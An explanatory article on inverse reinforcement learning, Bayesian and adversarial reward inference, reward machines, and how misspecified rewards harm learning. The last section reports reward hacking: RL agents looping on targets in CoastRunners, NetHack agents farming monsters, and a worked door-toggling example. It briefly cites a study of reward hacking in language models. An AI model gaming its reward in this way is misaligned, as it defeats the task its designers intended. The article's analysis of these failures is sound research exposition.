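# Inferring reward machines from a few expert demonstrations with hierarchical Bayesian inference

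## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to increase the total of the numerical rewards it receives after each action. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, and for many tasks that is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Both researchers could drive competently, but they did not believe they could state how much weight each factor should get. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an expert performs the task, and an algorithm infers a reward function that the expert's behaviour appears to pursue.

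A reward machine is a small automaton that sets the reward according to what has happened so far in a task. For example, it might reward an agent for opening a door only after the agent has found a key. An engineer can often specify the stages of such a machine without knowing how much reward each step should give. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) presents a method for inferring these amounts from a few expert demonstrations. The method draws on Bayesian and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Like most work on IRL, it models the agent and its environment as a Markov decision process.

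### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states the environment can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives the number the agent receives at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

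A policy is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Take a cleaning robot on a grid of six cells:

| top left | top middle | charger |
|---|---|---|
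| start | bottom middle | stairwell |

The state is the cell the robot occupies. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the charger gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the episode ends at the charger or the stairwell. With γ = 0.9, the route up, right, right reaches the charger on the third move, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. A route with two wasted moves leads to the same reward later, so discounting lowers its return to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

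IRL also needs the Q-value, Q(s, a, R), which is the expected return, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In the top middle cell, moving right has a Q-value of 1. Moving left has a Q-value of 0.81, because the robot then enters the charger on its third move instead of its first.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

In IRL, the MDP's reward function is unknown, and we have demonstrations instead. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by an expert, without rewards. The task is to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, or close to it.

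Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of solutions for the case where the expert's whole policy is known. Call the expert's action in each state action 1. In the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for the expert's action and for the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the expert's expected return from each state. So the condition requires that the expert's action lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

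If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds. A zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. In this setting, where the task never ends, a reward that is the same in every state also satisfies the condition. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not remove it.

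The all-zero reward is easy to detect and reject. Ambiguity about states the expert never visited is more troublesome. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that some differences between candidate rewards, such as overall scale, never change the optimal policy, while many others do, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration contains.

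Two rewards can fit a demonstration equally well but lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the expert in the grid goes up, right, right. The reward "1 for the charger" fits this behaviour. So does "1 for the charger, and −1 for entering the bottom middle cell", because the demonstration never enters that cell. If a box then blocks the top left cell, the only route left runs through the bottom middle. Under the first reward, this route still returns 0.81, so the robot goes to the charger. Under the second, it returns −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, so the best policy is to stay at the start forever.

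### Choosing by margin or by entropy

Since the data do not determine a single reward, every IRL method adds a preference for some rewards over others. Among the solutions, Ng and Russell's method looks for a reward under which the expert's action beats the next best action by as much as possible. It caps the size of rewards so that this gap cannot grow without limit. A second term favours small rewards and pushes the reward in most states towards zero. The all-zero reward scores poorly on the first criterion because it produces no gap.

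Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm for larger problems. They described each state by k known features, such as "in the right-hand lane" or "has just hit a car", and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ holds the policy's average discounted total for each feature. The algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, runs reinforcement learning with those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list and repeats. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. At that point, some mixture of the policies on the list scores within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual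 reward.

A margin method fits best when the expert is better than the alternatives. Human experts hesitate and make mistakes, and a slightly clumsy trajectory may not be optimal under any interesting reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaces the demand for optimality with a probability distribution over behaviour. The method chooses the most spread-out distribution (the one with the highest entropy) among those whose average feature totals match the expert's, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. When each action has only one possible outcome, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a clumsy trajectory is improbable but still possible. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

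When actions have uncertain outcomes, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, because that entropy includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Training alternates between computing the best policy for the current weights, with a bonus for randomness, and raising the weights of features whose totals are higher for the expert than for the policy. The result is a single reward function, with no indication of how many others would fit the demonstrations equally well.

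### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidates and give each a probability. For this they need a model of how an expert acts under a given reward, and they use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, write it out in full:

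P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′, R)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The number α expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert picks at random, and as α grows the expert comes close to always choosing the best action. Bayes' rule then combines the demonstrations D with a prior P(R), the probability that each reward had before any data:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

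Suppose the robot stands in a cell with only two exits, one to the charger and one to the stairwell. Under the reward "1 for the charger", the two moves have Q-values 1 and 0. With α = 2, the expert moves to the charger with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. Under the alternative, a reward of zero everywhere, each move has probability 0.5. Suppose the expert chooses the charger three times. The charger reward assigns these choices probability 0.88³ ≈ 0.68, and the zero reward assigns them 0.5³ = 0.125. If the two rewards have equal prior probability, the posterior probability of the charger reward is 0.68/(0.68 + 0.125), or 0.85.

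The all-zero reward passes a test of optimality whatever the expert does. Under the Boltzmann model, however, it predicts that the expert chooses at random with equal probability, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against it. This evidence builds slowly. One choice gives a posterior of 0.64 for the nonzero reward, and ten give more than 0.99. With three choices, even a flawless expert could not push this posterior above 8/9, because choosing at random produces the same three choices one time in eight.

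Add a third candidate, "−1 for the stairwell, nothing for the charger". The Q-values become 0 and −1. Their difference is still 1, the probability is still 0.88, and no number of choices in this cell will separate the third reward from the first. Choices elsewhere can. In the top middle cell of the grid, "1 for the charger" gives a move to the right probability 0.31, while the stairwell penalty gives all four moves 0.25, since none of them enters the stairwell. One observation there shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.26. (Doubling every reward and halving α also leaves every probability unchanged, so demonstrations alone cannot fix both the scale of the rewards and the reliability of the expert.)

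When several rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, the prior determines which is most probable. Ramachandran and Amir list several priors. A uniform prior gives equal probability to all rewards up to some maximum, a Laplace prior makes rewards near zero most likely for most states, and a Beta prior suits planning tasks in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method, given an optimal and fully known expert policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. At least one of the older preferences among rewards was therefore equivalent to a prior, though nobody had stated it as one.

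An agent that must act on a posterior over rewards minimizes its expected loss by following the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the most probable reward can represent the posterior poorly, because the posterior typically has several peaks.

Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation. No formula gives the average, so their algorithm estimates it by drawing samples. It proposes a small change to the current reward, always accepts the change if the posterior rises, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Because it uses only this ratio, it doesn't need to compute the posterior's normalising constant, which is intractable. But each proposal needs Q-values, which require solving the MDP or at least updating the previous solution. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer judged Bayesian IRL hard to scale and knew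 of it being shown to work only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

### Adversarial imitation

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a model to predict the expert's action in each state, without learning a reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) explains that this tends to work only with a lot of data. Small errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors compound. IRL avoids this because it scores whole trajectories, but many IRL algorithms run a complete round of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward.

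Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL after the title of their paper, trains a discriminator and a learner's policy against each other. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a given state and action came from the expert or the learner. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator trains on the new data and the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores as more expert-like. As the policy improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. GAIL does not need to solve the task fully each time the discriminator changes.

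The learner is trained to visit states and take actions about as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon show that it should not have to match the expert exactly, because in a large environment a finite set of demonstrations never includes most state-action pairs. Exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting those pairs merely because the data are limited. The discriminator gives a smoother measure of how far the learner's frequencies are from the expert's.

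GAIL outputs a policy but no reward function that someone could inspect or reuse in a changed environment, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count it fully as IRL. However, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Finn and colleagues with showing in 2016 that adversarial training becomes maximum-entropy IRL when the discriminator has a particular form that includes the reward as a component. Zhou and Li build on this later line of work.

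### What a few demonstrations leave undecided

"Few demonstrations" refers to how much the expert must do, not how often the learner may act in the environment. Ho and Ermon's learner cannot ask the expert for more data, yet it acts in the environment in every round of training. Abbeel and Ng also treat the two separately. Their experiments count how many times an expert must show the task, and they do not use the demonstrations to learn how the environment responds to actions. Zhou and Li need only a few demonstrations, but training runs on one of their tasks extend to millions of environment steps. This trade-off works well when a person's time is expensive and simulation is cheap, but much less well for a physical robot that wears out.

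More practice in the environment does not make up for missing demonstrations. The robot can learn what happens when it enters the bottom middle cell by practicing, but only the expert's choices show whether the expert would have minded, and a short demonstration contains few of them.

How many demonstrations suffice depends largely on how many unknowns the reward has. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm comes within ε of the expert's return if it has at least

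2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of features k appears in this bound, and the number of states does not. As a forecast the bound is useless. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε set to 1% of the largest possible return, it asks for about ten million demonstrations.

Their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, they let the reward depend only on which of 64 square blocks a cell belonged to, so the algorithm had to find 64 numbers instead of 16,384. A few demonstrations then brought it close to the expert's performance, well ahead of methods that copied actions. It needed even fewer when they told it which blocks had a non-zero reward. In a driving simulator with 15 features, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to imitate each of five driving styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. They picked the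 final policy by inspection. Because they had no true reward to score it by, they judged the likeness qualitatively and compared each learned policy's feature totals with the expert's. For the collision-seeking style, the total for the collision feature was 0.13 for the learned policy and 0.12 for the expert.

In all these cases, somebody supplied structure in advance, and the demonstrations only had to determine the rest. That structure can be wrong. Ho and Ermon note that if no weighting of the chosen features describes what the expert cares about, the learner is not guaranteed to imitate the expert. But they also note that a reward function that can take any shape easily overfits a finite set of demonstrations.

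Rewards based on features of the current state are a poor fit for tasks with stages. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's choice depends only on the present state, and they tested their method on adventure games whose states record facts such as whether the agent holds a key and whether a door is locked. Their prior links the rewards of states that differ in a single fact, reasoning that a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. This works as long as the state records everything relevant about the past. If the agent sees only the tiles in front of it, or if the reward should depend on how many times it has already opened the same door, the current state is not enough, and the reward function needs its own memory.

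## Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives a reward function this kind of memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that a learner usually gets its reward function as a black box. It can query the function for the current step's reward, but it has no access to the task's structure, such as a division into two stages. A reward machine gives the learner that structure to use.

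### Nodes, labels and the patrol task

The machine does not read raw environment states. It reads labels, which are high-level events or conditions such as "door unlocked" or "in room A". A labelling function L maps each environment state to its label. In its simplest form, a reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of nodes, each of which records how far the task has advanced
- an initial node, u₀
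- a finite set of labels
- a transition function δᵤ, where δᵤ(u, ℓ) is the next node when the machine is at node u and reads label ℓ
- a reward function δᵣ, where δᵣ(u, ℓ) is the reward for that move

Some machines also have terminal nodes, which end the episode. In richer variants, a label can be the set of all events that hold at a step, so a move can require "at the office, and no decoration broken". A node can also output a reward function of state and action instead of a single number. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) needed this in *Reward Machines* to penalize a simulated robot at every step for the force it applied to its joints.

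A standard example is the patrol task, in which an agent must repeatedly visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) sets the task on a four-by-four grid, where each cell is labelled with its room. The reward machine has four nodes. Label A moves it from u₀ to u₁, B from u₁ to u₂, C from u₂ to u₃, and D from u₃ back to u₀. At each node, any other label leaves the node unchanged. The move from u₃ to u₀ gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

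Suppose the agent starts in room A, wanders through two more of its cells, and then enters B and C. The labels are A, A, A, B, C. In the convention of Shehab and colleagues, the starting cell also produces a label, so the machine makes five moves:

| Label read | Node before | Node after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| A | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| A | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| B | u₁ | u₂ | 0 |
| C | u₂ | u₃ | 0 |

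If the agent now enters room D, it receives 1 and the patrol starts again. Going back to room A first has no effect at u₃. This machine adds no penalty for detours, but a detour delays the reward, and discounting then lowers its value.

### The product with the environment

In a smaller building for the same task, each room is a single cell whose only exit leads to a central hall, and the hall's label never changes the machine's state. Stepping from the hall into room D gives a reward of 1 if the agent has completed A, B and C since the last reward, and 0 otherwise. The state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so no function of these three alone can return both rewards. The reward is therefore not Markovian in the environment's own states.

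It becomes Markovian once the state includes the node. The product is the decision process whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a node. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

P′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

r′ = δᵣ(u, L(s′)).

The environment state changes as before, and the machine state then updates deterministically from the new label. The right-hand side depends only on the current pair, the action and the next state, not on earlier history. Stepping into D gives a reward of 1 from (hall, u₃) and 0 from (hall, u₂). Any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the product without modification.

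The best action in the hall depends entirely on the node. With γ = 0.9 and moves that always succeed, the Q-values there are:

| Node | Enter A | Enter B | Enter C | Enter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | **0.93** | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| u₁ | 0.93 | **1.15** | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| u₂ | 1.15 | 1.15 | **1.42** | 1.15 |
| u₃ | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | **1.76** |

An agent that observes only its cell cannot follow this table. If it always picks the same room, it never earns a reward. Its best option is to choose rooms at random, which makes a full patrol take 32 moves on average instead of eight.

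The drawback of the product is its size. Sixteen cells and four nodes make 64 pairs, though not all of them occur. For instance, an agent in room A is never at u₀, because entering the room immediately moves the machine to another node.

A machine with one node can express any reward that depends only on the current step. With more nodes, it can also express rewards that depend on patterns in the history that a finite automaton can recognise, such as sequences, loops and conditions. Rewarding an agent for only the first three times it opens a door takes four nodes. No reward machine can express a reward that keeps growing each time the agent opens the door, because a finite set of nodes cannot keep an unlimited count.

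### Learning with a known machine

Plain Q-learning on the product treats (hall, u₀) and (hall, u₃) as unrelated states, so what the agent learns about the building at one node doesn't help it at another. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoided this in 2018 with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each node and updates all of them after every step.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. For every node u, whether or not the machine is at that node, QRM works out the next node u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)) and the reward r = δᵣ(u, L(s′)). It then makes the update

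Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a)],

where η is the learning rate. (If the episode ends at s′ or u′, the term with γ drops out.)

Suppose an agent has just started learning in the small building, with every estimate at zero and η = 0.5. The machine is at u₀, and the agent happens to enter room D from the hall. Plain Q-learning records only that this step earned nothing. QRM records the same for u₀, u₁ and u₂, but at u₃ the step would have earned 1, so QRM raises its estimate for entering D from the hall at u₃ to 0.5. The agent will therefore have a reason to choose D the first time it reaches u₃.

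These invented experiences are valid because the node does not affect the environment. The step from the hall into D would have had the same probability at any node, so it is a fair sample for all of them. In a supplement to the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues show that each QRM update is equivalent to an ordinary Q-learning update on the product. With a table of values, QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as Q-learning does, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

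The argument fails if the node carries information about what can happen next. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues) describes a world where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Entering a room and finding a cookie is possible at the node for "button pressed" and impossible at the node for "no cookie yet". Reusing that step at the "no cookie yet" node would bias that node's values.

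The 2020 paper recast the idea as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each step, CRM generates one experience per node and passes them to any learner that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. CRM and QRM are identical when the learned values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per node, while CRM trains a single network that takes the node as an input. CRM is much easier to implement, but in one comparison it needed a far wider network to match QRM.

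### What the experiments found

The 2018 experiments compared QRM with plain Q-learning and two versions of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a task into subtasks with their own policies. The other methods also ran on the product, so they had the same memory as QRM. The comparison therefore measures what the learner gains from the machine's structure beyond knowing the current node.

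In an office grid with four tasks, such as bringing coffee to an office without stepping on decorations, QRM quickly learned to solve every task optimally. The hierarchical methods converged to worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when training stopped. QRM also outperformed the other methods on ten crafting tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft, and on ten tasks with moving balls in a continuous space, where the convergence guarantee does not apply.

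These experiments trained on several tasks at once, which suits QRM because a step taken for one task also updates the nodes of all the others. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this had given the impression that the method worked only for multiple tasks, and they added single-task runs. On the hardest office task, CRM still beat Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

The same paper tested CRM on two tasks with a simulated cheetah-like robot. In the first, the robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. CRM averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the same learning algorithm without counterfactual experience was no better than random, even after 30 million steps. In the second, the robot had to pass a chain of points and received the 1,000 only at the last. CRM was unreliable on this task because steps near the start earn no reward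 at any node, so relabelling them adds nothing new to learn from. *Do It for HER* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simulated car in a parking lot, where CRM helped as the automaton grew but helped little when the goal itself was hard to find.

CRM needs less experience than Q-learning but more computation, because it makes one update per node. On the ten Minecraft-like tasks, it took 49 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 minutes for Q-learning. The extra computation is worthwhile when each step takes up a robot's time, but not when simulating a step takes almost no time or computation.

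More recent work keeps the reward machine but changes the learning algorithm. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) tests QR-MaxRM, which learns a model of the environment. When given the reward machine, QR-MaxRM converged within 3,800 to 5,800 interactions on the four largest benchmarks, while QRM needed between half a million and ten million. QRM is therefore no longer the standard for sample efficiency, at least in environments with discrete actions.

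Counterfactual updates remain useful on their own. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without them over 50 runs in each of two environments. Their automaton determines the environment's dynamics rather than its rewards, so they reused a step only for nodes that share the same dynamics. For a learner that was given the automaton, the updates raised the average return over the first 100,000 steps by 3.4 points in a medical gridworld and 16.2 points in a traffic task. Each step updated an average of 2.3 nodes in the gridworld and 5.7 in the traffic task, which probably explains part of the difference.

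A learner could get its memory from a long window of past states instead of a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) compares the two approaches. QRM reached the optimal score, and a deep Q-network given the last 100 states did worse.

### Subgoal lists, reward shaping and hierarchies

A list of subgoals fixes the order in which the agent must complete them. In the Minecraft-like grid, the list for building a bridge is "get iron, get wood, use factory", although the agent could just as well get the wood first. A reward machine can allow both orders by branching, with one node for "has iron", another for "has wood" and a third for "has both". It can also loop, as the patrol machine does. It can end the episode when the agent breaks something and give different rewards for different outcomes.

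Reward shaping adds to an existing reward to guide learning. In the standard form, the designer chooses a potential Φ for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A reward machine defines the task itself, so changing its rewards can change which policy is best. The 2020 paper combines the two by treating the machine as a small decision process and computing the potentials from it automatically. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, this adds 0.09 to the reward of each step before the agent has coffee and 0.1 afterwards. The extra rewards sped up Q-learning and CRM in the grids but did not help in the continuous environments.

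Hierarchical reinforcement learning also divides a task into parts, but it typically trains each part to finish as soon as possible. In the office grid, the subtask "get coffee" leads the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when a more distant one is closer to the office and would make the whole trip shorter. The cheetah robot had the same problem when a hierarchical learner built from the reward machine controlled it. It ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot, completing about six laps, compared with nine for CRM. CRM learned to brake before the turn because the value of reaching a node includes the rewards that come later. Hierarchies have an advantage when rewards are rare, since each subtask provides its own training signal. On the chain of points, the hierarchical learner performed best of the methods tested.

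### What somebody has to write

All of these learners start from a finished machine, so someone must first specify the nodes and transitions, program a labelling function that detects the events, and choose the rewards. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, argue that this manual work by experts has confined reward machines to task-specific uses. The labels can also be wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, note that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect event detection, which real sensors rarely provide.

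In the early experiments, from 2018, every task gave a reward of 1 for completion and nothing else, so designers did not have to weigh one reward against another. The choice is harder if, for example, breaking a decoration in the office carries a penalty but does not end the task. Suppose the short route takes ten moves and breaks a decoration on the fifth, while the clean route takes fourteen. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for delivery, the routes return 0.387 and 0.254 before any penalty, so the agent takes the clean route only if the penalty exceeds about 0.20. Two designers who both think decorations matter a little might choose penalties of 0.15 and 0.25, and their agents would take different routes.

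Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote in 2020 that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of designing a reward that leads to the intended behaviour. They suggested, as future work, that a user could draw the graph of the machine and use IRL to learn the reward function at each node. Zhou and Li's method divides the work in much the same way.

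## How a misspecified reward harms learning

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and the task its designer intended. The agent may learn slowly or not at all because rewards are too rare to find or lead it in the wrong direction. It may instead learn efficiently to do something the designer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

Designers often cause reward hacking while trying to speed up learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from NetHack, a computer game in which the player must bring an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends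 a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monster after monster.

### Slow or failed learning

A reward can describe a task correctly and still be nearly useless for training. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

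Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task during training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Some of these functions may describe the wrong task, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A smaller test used 107 expert-written functions that were correct at least in the grid's easy layouts. One of them led to 232,055 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, with one deep reinforcement learning algorithm and 107 with another. The gap shrank in 30 further runs but remained large.

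How fast an agent learns from a reward therefore depends partly on the algorithm and its settings. Using a reward machine does not by itself prevent poor learning. Zhou and Li report that agents learned nothing in five million steps from a reward machine whose values were set by hand.

### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent must reach a goal worth 1, and 40 steps come before the one that earns it. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 at the start. To encourage progress, the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for opening a door on the way. This seems harmless, since it is only a twentieth of the main reward. But the agent can close the door and open it again, which earns 0.05 on every second step:

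0.05 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2.5.

Opening the door once and walking to the goal returns about 0.72, which is less than staying at the door returns, so the best policy is to stay there forever. A time limit does not help much, because an agent at the door collects 0.87 in the 41 steps it takes to earn the goal reward. Changing the discount factor does not help much either, because with these rewards staying at the door returns more than going to the goal at every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the designer would have to cut the door reward to less than about 0.014 to make going to the goal the better policy.

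The best-known real case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues describe how an agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. An agent can behave this way without being deceitful. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in language models, points out that such a model optimises exactly what its training rewards.

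### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way in 1999 to add guiding rewards without creating such loops. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, credits them with the form of shaping already described, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is the potential of a state. Over a trajectory of n steps, the discounted additions are

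[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

All the potentials in between cancel. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, and every trajectory from s₀ receives the same total, −Φ(s₀). In a task that ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Adding the same amount to every option cannot change which is best. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that in tasks without an end, the additions preserve the whole ranking of behaviours, provided they all start from the same distribution of states.

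In the door example, the designer could set the potential to 0 while the door is closed and to 0.0505 while it is open. Opening the door then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.0505 = 0.05, as before. Closing it one step later gives −0.0505, which is discounted to −0.05, so a full cycle adds nothing to the return. An agent that leaves the door open and walks on also loses the 0.05, mostly when it reaches the goal. Because the shaping rewards cancel in both cases, the agent's best policy is again to go to the goal.

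The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora proves that a Q-learning agent with this shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow learning. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, Q-values that start too low can make the length of the search grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee, so they can change the best policy.

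Potential-based shaping cannot correct a task reward that specifies the wrong goal. If the 0.05 for each opening is part of the task's own reward, as the points for targets are in CoastRunners, then staying at the door remains optimal whatever potential the designer adds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. None of these changes would help here, because staying at the door would still be optimal.

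### How experts get rewards wrong

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the food-and-water grid. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings. The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the plain reward, which is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to equally good behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

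One participant assigned rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. In a layout where the food is nine steps from the water, an agent that walks to the food without becoming thirsty earns 2.7 on the way (9 × 0.3). It then earns about 10 by eating for about ten steps until thirst returns, and loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while drinking earns up to 0.3 per step. Most trips go worse, since the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food.

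Booth and colleagues trace such errors mainly to designers judging each situation on its own. Eighty-three percent of participants reasoned this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Nearly all added rewards for intermediate conditions, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 had tried and discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm.

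The study used a single small grid, and many of its experts were students. Later experiments tested whether feedback helps designers. Muslimani and colleagues developed a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. In their 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task, and they picked a reward that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw the score.

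*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) then reported a harder test. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Five saw how much reward their weights gave to example landings, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts for the first group and 63% for the second. The groups were small, so both figures are rough, with standard errors of 20 and 18 percentage points. Setting the weights was still slow, as participants adjusted them 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

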